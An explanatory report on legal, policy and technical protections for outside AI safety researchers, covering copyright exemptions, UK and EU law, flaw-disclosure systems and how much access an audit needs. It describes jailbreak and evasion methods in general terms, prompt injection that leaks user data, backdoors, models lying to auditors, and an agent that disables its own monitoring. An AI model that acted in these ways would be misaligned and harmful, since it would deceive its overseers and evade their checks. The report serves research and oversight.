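OpenAI's confidentiality rule was also stricter than the one in the paper. The paper's rule usually leaves a researcher free to publish once the agreed period ends, but OpenAI required researchers to wait until its security team authorized publication, and 90 days was only the team's target for doing so.

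OpenAI and Google had no immediate comment for *Computerworld*. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat that most of the companies the researchers had approached were willing to talk, but that he knew of no firm commitments. He took OpenAI's change as a sign that companies "might actually be willing to go some of the way with us".

Progress after that was slow. In February 2025 Stanford HAI still found no major developer with comprehensive protections for outside evaluation, and OpenAI (2026) did not launch a public bounty for safety problems other than security holes until March 2026. One reason, which Klyman and colleagues had heard by June 2024, was that some companies liked the idea of such protections, but many of their lawyers saw no point in taking on a risk that the law did not require. Several companies said they would not change their policies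 until the government made them. The three researchers therefore asked Congress to write a safe harbor for AI research into law, and they had already backed a petition to the Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201.

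## Attempts to protect researchers by law, 2023–2026

While companies' lawyers were advising against voluntary promises, researchers also asked governments for protection. In the United States they began with Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because Congress had already created a procedure for exceptions to it.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 can forbid people to bypass a digital lock even if they want to use the work behind it legally. Every three years, anyone may petition the Copyright Office for an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, gathers evidence, consults NTIA and advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lasts three years and can be renewed. Under the standard described in the Federal Register notice, petitioners have to show by "the preponderance of the evidence" that the ban is hurting lawful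 uses or probably will in the next three years.

Security researchers already had an exemption, but it was unclear whether that exemption covered testing for bias. The exemption also required them to work on a lawfully acquired device or with the operator's permission, and someone testing ChatGPT uninvited has neither.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to study bias in generative AI models. According to the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council asked to extend it to other non-security problems, such as copyright infringement and sexual imagery. Klyman, Longpre and other academics filed in support. The first draft had covered "alignment" research, a term most common among people who worry about advanced AI. The academics had the term changed to "trustworthiness", which they considered better known and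 broader.

The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner each sent a letter stressing the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy.

Copyright holders and software companies opposed the petition. The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs argued that manufacturers were putting AI into players and televisions, so a broad exemption might let people break the locks on films. A coalition of creators and copyright owners objected that the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break. The coalition's lawyer, Steven Englund, said at the April 2024 hearing that if fear of breaching a service's terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter", because the Copyright Office could not protect anyone from a contract claim. The coalition also objected to making new AI law through a "back-door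 mechanism" while legislators were still working on it.

### Why the Copyright Office refused

The Register recommended refusing the request in October 2024, and the Librarian adopted all her recommendations, according to the US Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). But the Register accepted much of the researchers' case. She called the research socially important and thought it was probably lawful under copyright law. Even if it did involve copying protected software, she thought all four factors that courts weigh in fair use cases would favor the researchers.

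She first narrowed the request to generative AI that people use over the internet, because the researchers had given no examples of Section 1201 hindering work on televisions, phones or models they ran themselves. This resolved most of the Blu-ray objection. She then concluded, for two reasons, that Section 1201 was not what was hindering their research.

The company controls the service, so it can suspend an account, retire a model or stop showing the probabilities behind an answer, regardless of copyright law. Longpre and colleagues' own paper had argued for a technical safe harbor because legal safe harbors "do not prevent account suspensions", and the Register quoted that warning as evidence against a copyright exemption.

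Her other reason was that the researchers were probably not circumventing anything. Section 1201 protects a measure that "effectively controls access to a work", meaning that a user must normally supply information or apply a process to gain access. She considered three obstacles.

A password check is a standard example of an access control, and hacking past one could violate Section 1201. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or borrows a colleague's, gives the system a valid password. Most trial courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission. The Register of Copyrights added that she was not endorsing the conduct.

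Rate limits require users to slow down but not to supply anything. The researchers had described software that waits longer after each error message, a method explained in OpenAI's documentation. The Register thought this was closer to obeying the limit than evading it. The researchers had also mentioned rotating internet addresses so that requests seem to come from different places. The Register was more tentative about this, but she cited an Indiana case in which a court had rejected a similar claim because the website was still open to visitors from other addresses.

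A company can safeguard a model by filtering questions and answers, adding hidden instructions to a user's prompt, or training the model to refuse. The Register reasoned that none of these works like a lock, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through without a key. In one study that the researchers cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. A jailbreak prompt is also processed like any other prompt. The closest thing to lock-picking in the record was adding strings of seemingly random text to a request, and she doubted that even this would count.

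NTIA agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. In its view, a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions has circumvented a technical measure, because the company trained the model not to disclose them. NTIA therefore supported an exemption. The disagreement matters to security researchers, who often extract hidden instructions to see how a product works.

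The Register also found no example of a project that anyone had abandoned because of Section 1201. The study *MasterKey* had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions, but it did not describe the law as a deterrent. Reid Southen had opened two more Midjourney accounts and finished his work, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

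This standard was hard to meet because people who drop a project on a lawyer's advice rarely say so publicly. Still, the Register was probably right that an exemption would have helped little. It would not have prevented contract claims or suspensions, and she worried that granting it might imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal. A researcher sued by a company can cite her reasoning as respectable authority, but it does not provide immunity, because she had little evidence to judge and a court could read the statute differently.

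She invited researchers to try again with better evidence. Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026, according to the US Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). In October the office grouped the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must file evidence by December 7 and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due a month later. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which the office will reconsider. Security researchers should therefore keep theirs until 2030.

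Researchers would need new evidence to get a different answer from the Register about AI, such as a project dropped specifically over Section 1201 or a useful test that requires breaking encryption. They might still fail, since the Register had "significant reservations" about authorizing people to use other companies' servers without permission, partly because answering large numbers of prompts costs money.

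### When the test itself is a crime

The Hacking Policy Council's examples of research beyond security included getting a model to produce synthetic child abuse material. A copyright exemption would not have protected anyone who tried this from prosecution under laws against such material.

US federal law bans possessing a computer-generated image that is indistinguishable from one of a real child in a sexually explicit act. A separate statute covers obscene images of children in any style, including drawings, and producing one can bring five to twenty years in prison. Neither law has an exception for research. Someone charged with possession has a defense if she had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a proper test of an image generator might involve hundreds of prompts. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing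 obscene AI-generated images at home, on First Amendment grounds, but let stand a charge of producing them, which a tester arguably does when a prompt succeeds.

AI companies' own staff face the same problem. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy doesn't help, since it concerns only computer-access crimes. A cautious tester can check whether a model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, and infer that it could combine the two. But this doesn't show whether a safeguard against the combination works, which is what the company most needs to know.

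The law also impeded testing in Britain. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who had not consented. Developers therefore could not verify that their safeguards worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child abuse images online, saw reports of AI-generated material rise from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

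The government responded with a power for ministers to authorize particular testers, who then have a defense to the relevant offenses. Ministers can choose AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. They may attach conditions, charge fees to cover their costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorization. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The power became law in the Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on April 29, 2026, as the law firm Kingsley Napley reports in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026). It protects nobody until ministers make detailed regulations, which both houses of Parliament must approve. After that, ministers can add or remove testers without another vote.

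The same law creates a further risk for everyone else. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which was not yet in force in August 2026, will make it an offense in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating child abuse images, with a maximum of five years in prison. An ordinary image generator should fall outside the offense, which covers things "made or adapted" for that purpose. But a researcher who retrained an open model to see how easily criminals could do the same might have made an illegal program. Trying to prevent crime is a defense, but she would have to prove that she was doing so.

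Licensing suits this kind of testing better than most. The images are illegal to possess, a few specialist organizations already handle them, and few people would want a rule that let any self-described researcher make them. The drawback is that the government chooses the testers. A critic of a particular company would need ministers' approval before starting, and authorization does not require any company to test its model or give her access to it. Some campaigners wanted the government to go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

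### Reforming the UK Computer Misuse Act

Security researchers face a broader problem in Britain, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence for the basic offense is two years. Good motives are no defense, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a hospital's system and enters the system to confirm it may commit the same offense as someone who breaks in to steal data.

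The CyberUp Campaign, a security industry coalition, has pressed for a statutory defense since 2020. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. This would protect researchers more firmly than the US charging policy, because a defendant could rely on it in court regardless of prosecutors' judgment.

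How much a legal defense would help AI researchers depends on its wording. A defense limited to "vulnerabilities" might not cover tests for bias, but bias testers are also less likely to need it because they can usually work through an ordinary account.

### Europe's right to platform data

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to give researchers data through two routes. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

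Researchers can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who saw them. They can belong to a nonprofit instead of a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They must also be studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to fundamental rights, elections and public health.

To get data that is not public, a researcher must become a "vetted researcher". She must be affiliated with a research organization and commit to publishing the results free of charge. She applies to a national regulator, and the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. In many cases the regulator is Ireland's, because so many platforms have their European headquarters there. The platform may ask for changes if disclosure would create a serious security weakness or expose trade secrets. Researchers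 have been able to use this procedure since October 29, 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

Companies have been slow to open up even their public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had put researchers through burdensome procedures that often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access. X's terms had barred eligible researchers from scraping public data.

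Article 40 covers AI models only indirectly. A company that sells access to a language model through a programming interface is not running a platform or a search engine. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. If a designated platform builds a chatbot into its service, as X has done with Grok, researchers can ask for data about the risks it creates there, such as how often it posted sexual images of real people.

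Even then, researchers would get records of what a system had done. Article 40 does not entitle anyone to jailbreak a model or see its weights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals separately with outside evaluation of models.

### What each route protects against

| Route | Who could use it | Lawsuits | Prosecution | Lost accounts or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption, refused in 2024 | Good-faith AI researchers | Section 1201 claims only | Section 1201 charges only | No protection |
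| UK authorized testing | Testers chosen by ministers | No protection | Offenses involving the prohibited images | No protection |
| UK computer-misuse defense, under consideration in December 2025 | Security researchers who meet the safeguards | Depends on the wording | Charges of unauthorized access | No protection |
| EU Article 40 | Eligible researchers studying designated services | Some protection for collecting public data | No general immunity | A right to data, but not to an account for testing |

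The UK measures address the more frightening risk, prison, while Article 40 addresses a more common one, a company's refusal to share data. If X refused to give data to a doctoral student studying how it recommends posts, she could get a regulator to overrule the company. But to test whether Grok could help someone make a nerve agent, she would still have to ask it, and X's parent company could close her account for asking.

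## Reporting flaws and company promises not to retaliate, 2025–2026

The safe harbor that researchers proposed in 2024 would have protected people who reported their findings under a company's disclosure policy. Many AI companies had no such policy, or had one that covered only security flaws. Someone who found that a chatbot gave women worse medical advice might not have qualified, because no one would have accepted the report. Legal protection alone would not have fixed the chatbot either. From 2025 the campaigners therefore put much of their effort into designing a reporting system.

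Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies. Another 40% paid bounties, and the rest took reports without paying or listed only a contact address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Two-thirds of those policies included some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI.

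Of these 48 companies, nine accepted reports of ways to steal a model and one refused them, but only three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight refused them. Google said it refused them because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is sound if the model only swears at the person who tricked it, but not if it explains how to hurt someone else.

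Piao and colleagues also examined 320 public incidents involving AI companies and found that most concerned harmful content, which the policies often exclude. The incidents came from a database that journalists and users contribute to, and these contributors are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen model. Still, they would often have had no official place to report the incidents.

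### The 2025 proposal

Campaigners tried out a reporting process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Hundreds of red teamers tested a model against a written description of what it was supposed to do. They had to support their reports with statistics instead of a single bad answer, and an independent panel settled disputes.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* set out a fuller design the next year. Its co-first authors were Shayne Longpre of MIT, who had led the 2024 proposal, and Ruth Appel of Stanford. According to Bugcrowd, one of the bounty platforms, the 34 authors worked in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. HackerOne also joined the call. Both firms run reporting programs as a business, so they stood to gain if AI companies started more, but they also knew how such programs work.

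Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes three recommendations. The first is a standard flaw report, a structured notice to a developer about any defect, including those that aren't security holes. It borrows the common elements of software security reports so that engineers can reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. People filing reports would follow the usual good-faith rules.

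The second was for companies to run disclosure programs with both the legal and the technical safe harbor. The third was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected developer and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them. Appel argued for the center on the grounds that flaws are often "transferable," meaning that a weakness in one model may also exist in others with similar training data or design. A company that fixes such a flaw without disclosing it protects only its own users.

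### FLARE-AI

On July 1, 2026, several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source website for writing flaw reports and sending each one to several organizations. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared twelve existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several public databases. Only three let people report anonymously. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while one run by the research organization MITRE had 53. Eight of the twelve had some process for sharing reports, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers told their competitors about flaws.

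They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including nine people at AI developers, between June and August 2025. People who find flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted details such as the exact model version and whether the reporter had used the app or the programming interface. FLARE-AI therefore requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing people only those relevant to their case.

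The site uses the same form for all kinds of flaws, from biased hiring tools to jailbreaks, but it refuses reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to the proper authorities. Academics pointed out that a chatbot that flatters its users might do little harm to each of them but a great deal in total, so the team separated harm to individuals from harm to society.

The team tested early versions of the form by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had already found. The researchers found ambiguous terms and questions that needed an "unknown" option, which the team fixed. The sessions reasonably tested whether people could use the form, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues leave to future research whether it leads to more reports or quicker fixes. They also warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws could attract criminals. By default, FLARE-AI does not store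 reports on its own servers.

The larger uncertainty is whether reports will reach the right organizations and be acted on. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the site launched as a demonstration and that only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly from it. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that does not oblige the companies to act on the reports they receive.

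### One flaw, four companies

Suppose a researcher finds a method that bypasses the biological weapons safeguards in chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). She stops testing once she has enough evidence, and writes down which versions she tried and how often the method worked.

If the campaigners' system were fully running, she would file one report. In answer to its opening questions, she would say that nobody has been harmed yet, that someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and that it doesn't involve child abuse material. Because she lists four products, the site would suggest sending the report to all four developers and to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has since 1988 coordinated fixes for software flaws that affect several companies.

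The center would then agree with the researcher and the companies on a publication date, perhaps 90 days away. One company might block the method in two weeks and another in two months, while a third never answers. A shared deadline would prevent the silent company from suppressing the finding indefinitely and the fastest one from exposing the others by announcing its fix early. After the deadline, the researcher would publish a general account of the weakness and each company's response. She would withhold the prompts and the dangerous answers, especially if one of the models was still vulnerable.

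In 2026, outside researchers have to deal with each company separately. OpenAI takes rolling applications for a bounty on biological risks and requires those it accepts to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many harmful questions, and decides by its own criteria whether a method qualifies. Under its bounty rules, researchers may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

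Google directs researchers who find a jailbreak to the feedback buttons in its product. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research program MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method and no confirmation that anyone had received the report. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

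She would do better to write to the other three companies before she signs OpenAI's agreement, because once she signs, it may be unclear whether she can still warn them. Anthropic has a public form for jailbreaks that work consistently on questions about biological threats. In Anthropic's case, then, Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they argue that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak of this kind.

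Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary until the companies block a jailbreak. They would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but allow researchers to warn governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Because this would meet the safety concern, a company that still insisted on permanent silence would mostly be protecting its reputation.

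They also suspect that some companies ignore reports because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue the company later. That is possible, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a company having too few staff to handle the reports.

### HackerOne's safe harbor

In January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording that its clients can adopt to protect people who test their AI systems. It closely follows the legal half of the 2024 proposal. In HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company that adopts it promises to:

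- treat good-faith AI research as authorized
- exempt that research, to a limited extent, from terms of service that would interfere with it
- neither sue the researcher nor report her, even if she bypassed technical protections

Adopters also commit to supporting researchers if someone else brings a claim against them over authorized work, according to HackerOne (2026). The promises cover only systems the adopter owns or controls. A company that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model can therefore authorize tests of its own tool but can't waive OpenAI's rights.

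HackerOne's Gold Standard Safe Harbor, from 2022, covers research into security flaws. Before writing the AI version, the firm asked the Justice Department for guidance on how the department's charging policy applies to AI, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

HackerOne turns on the security version by default for new clients, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting the AI version doesn't change which products people may test, and the announced commitments don't include a promise to leave accounts open.

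Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report named a leading AI developer that had adopted the wording. HackerOne listed Anthropic among its customers, but a customer can use HackerOne's other services without making these promises.

### What the main developers changed

The table compares the policies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed in early 2024 with changes that developers had made by 2026, on six of the eight criteria.

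| Criterion | Met in early 2024 by | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public programming interface | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Cohere | Anthropic also has one |
| Researcher access program | OpenAI, Meta, Cohere; partly Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic offer both credits and group or individual seats |
| Bounty for security flaws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic also has one |
| Legal safe harbor | Partly OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere | Standard wording for AI research exists; HackerOne named no leading developer as an adopter at launch |
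| Explains how it enforces its rules | OpenAI, Anthropic | Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans |
| Appeals process | OpenAI, Inflection, Midjourney | OpenAI still has one |

The clearest progress is in bounties. In addition to its bounties for biological jailbreaks, OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety flaws that are not security holes, such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI assistant and makes it leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. This spares OpenAI's staff from investigating faults they can't reproduce, but an attack that works one time in ten could still harm many people if a criminal used it on thousands. The program still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the disclosure programs at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks too.

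Anthropic's disclosure rules vary by type of finding. For security flaws, it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. In 2026 it opened a channel for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks that requires no nondisclosure agreement, but its bounty for biological jailbreaks remains confidential. A policy that Anthropic posted on HackerOne gives the company "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, the power that campaigners objected to in 2024. The company added that it would generally presume good faith from people who follow the rules, which should reassure careful researchers unless the company disputes that they followed them.

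Account suspensions have received the least attention. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. That is far too many for staff to investigate each person's motives before banning them. But only a tiny fraction of the accounts are likely to belong to researchers, so a separate appeals route for them need not be expensive.

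### Rules that still get in the way

Companies' terms of service can also restrict researchers who never try to break a safeguard. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. OpenAI bans national-security uses without its review and approval, but the paper found no direct link for requesting approval. Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, which many psychologists and social scientists want to study. Several companies forbid users to pass a chatbot off as human, although psychology experiments often rely on temporary deception.

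Fairness researchers could also worry about OpenAI's clause against using the service to evaluate or classify people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". A researcher testing for discrimination may ask a model to classify people this way to see whether it will. If the people are invented, she can argue that she hasn't classified anyone, but she would be relying on OpenAI to agree.

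Davidson and colleagues studied documents and did not interview researchers, so they can't say how many projects these clauses have stopped. Some of the clauses probably target commercial products, and a company might never enforce them against a university. The proposed remedy is a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with ethical oversight. It would help academics more than journalists or independent testers, who usually have no ethics board.

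A researcher's own university can be an obstacle too. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programs that give researchers AI access or computing power, as they stood on September 19, 2026. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last. In eight or nine, depending on how one reads the terms, it was unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further action by her institution. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it.

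One university researcher received a 25-seat workspace for her scientific team and asked her university whether she and her supervised students could use it with public data. University policy required staff to consult the technology department even about free AI products. The department's system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had no substantive answer. This is one case, based on her own account, and 18 days is not long for a university. She had also expected to find many hidden institutional requirements in the programs' terms, but found only three.

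Her experience still poses a problem for the 2024 proposal that universities, rather than companies, vet AI testers. A technology department that takes weeks to consider public data and ordinary scientific work would probably take longer to consider a request to jailbreak a chatbot. Universities can at least make the process clear. The University of Maryland, for example, lists the ways its staff can get Anthropic's Claude and notes where it offers no central support.

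## How much access an audit needs

A researcher with permission to test a model still has to decide how many tests to run, and whether any number of tests could answer her question. Fairness researchers and frontier-safety testers can use the same basic statistics to calculate how many tests they need.

### Counting trials

An AI agent that switched off its own monitoring in only one task out of 10,000 would still do so a thousand times a day if customers ran ten million tasks daily.

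If a behavior has frequency p and the trials are independent, the chance of missing it in all n trials is (1 − p)^n. A tester who runs 10,000 trials has a 37% chance of missing a behavior that occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. She needs about 30,000 trials to bring that chance below 5%. If all of them are clean, she can rule out rates of 1 in 10,000 or higher at 95% confidence, but a test of that size would miss a behavior ten times rarer about three times in four.

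A fairness researcher usually looks for something more common. Say a résumé screener selects 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap right at the edge of the four-fifths rule. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs about 385 applications from each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The middle term measures how much individual decisions vary. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many applications.

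Limits on how fast an account can send requests affect the two tests very differently. At 50 messages a day, the 770 applications take 16 days, which is tedious but possible. The 30,000 agent tasks take 600 days. The company will probably have replaced the model by then, and trials on two different models can't be combined into a result about either. At 50 requests a minute, the same tests take about 15 minutes and ten hours. Brundage and colleagues include "permissive rate limits" in the minimum access that an auditor of advanced models should get.

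A tester who can see the model's scores for possible answers may need fewer trials. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that she can estimate directly how likely an answer is, instead of waiting for it to appear. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.01% on a yes-or-no question, one query can reveal that probability. This works less well for long answers, because a model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways.

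This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble the situations the tester cares about. An attacker looks for the one wording that works rather than picking prompts at random, so a tester learns little from 30,000 ordinary prompts about whether the attacker will find it.

### What testers can learn from inside a model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for letting auditors see more than a model's answers. It argues that testers with only black-box access have to guess which of a practically unlimited number of inputs will matter, and that they tend to miss jailbreaks and hidden triggers planted in the model, known as backdoors. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its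 stated reasons often don't match how it reached the answer.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the scores it gives possible answers. A tester can change a word in the prompt, check whether the forbidden answer has become more likely, keep the change if it has, and repeat. This can take many queries.

White-box access covers everything in the model itself, and it makes the search for inputs that produce a forbidden answer far more efficient. A tester who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the chance of that answer. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish, so a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Attackers already get some of this benefit by developing an attack on an open model and trying it on a closed one, which is how several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and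 Claude 2 were found. An auditor with only black-box access therefore has much the same tools as an attacker.

White-box access also lets auditors look at activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies, but she can't try every conversation. An auditor with the activations can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent its users' politics, which is better evidence that it doesn't flatter them than a few hundred even-handed replies.

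Third, auditors who have the weights can train the model further to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. This matters if the weights might leak or if customers can retrain the model themselves.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a company built and tested its model. Internal test results let auditors focus on what the company has not tried, and its code can save them weeks of setup. Training data can reveal problems at their source. For instance, researchers who searched widely used datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked.

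The paper surveys techniques that deeper access makes possible, but it doesn't measure how much they would improve any particular audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that plain queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and show what the system really does. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and examines when an auditor needs more. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), ordinary users and outside researchers also often see behavior that may not appear in controlled tests.

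### Measuring what access is worth

Sarah Cen, who co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, later helped test how much access an audit needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far into a model the auditors could see, how many queries they got, and how large they were, as a stand-in for computing power, and compared the results on three tasks.

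In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treats two groups. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries. For all but the smaller auditors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits the expected sampling error. With 50 queries per group and selection rates near 50%, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about ten percentage points, and seeing the model's internals does little to reduce that error.

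In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess, however many queries it had. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect auditor scores 1. Averaged over all the query and size budgets, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, and seeing all the internal layers added about another 0.11. That brings the average to roughly 0.7, so although access mattered most in this task, it didn't make the auditors reliable.

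The third task was to spot lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, which were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditors averaged 0.92 on the same scale with 100 example conversations and a view of one internal layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, they reached 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing.

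Companies and auditors could use these results to negotiate access. A company that won't show its model's internals could offer many more queries instead. That would work well for a bias audit and fairly well for a search for lies, but it would not help an auditor who suspects the company of swapping the answers.

The artificial auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the auditors of two models did no better than guessing. More training examples often made this worse, probably because the auditors had learned features specific to one kind of lie. A real auditor doesn't know in advance how a model might deceive her, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

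Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks can't represent auditing in general. The classifiers in the first two had only five inputs each, and the lies in the third came from a benchmark. They didn't test access to weights, training data or company documents, so their results don't show whether Casper and colleagues were right about those.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start with the conclusion an audit is meant to support. They define frontier AI auditing to include both checking a company's claims against confidential information and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards.

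The paper argues that auditors should judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, the public chatbot may be well protected while employees use a more powerful model with fewer restrictions, or the company may change a filter the week after the audit. The paper therefore sets out four levels of audit, each giving auditors more access and time than the last. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

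| Level | Time and cost | Access to systems | Access to the company | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with scores and the option to turn off safety filters | Some documents and interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
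| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the internals; all safeguards removable; samples of training and testing logs | Safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system or decision and interview all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
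| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At level 1, an auditor might report that she spent three weeks using a programming interface and "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the system can't. At level 2, she could also report that she had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Only at level 4 could she vouch for her findings even if the company were actively trying to fool her. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty.

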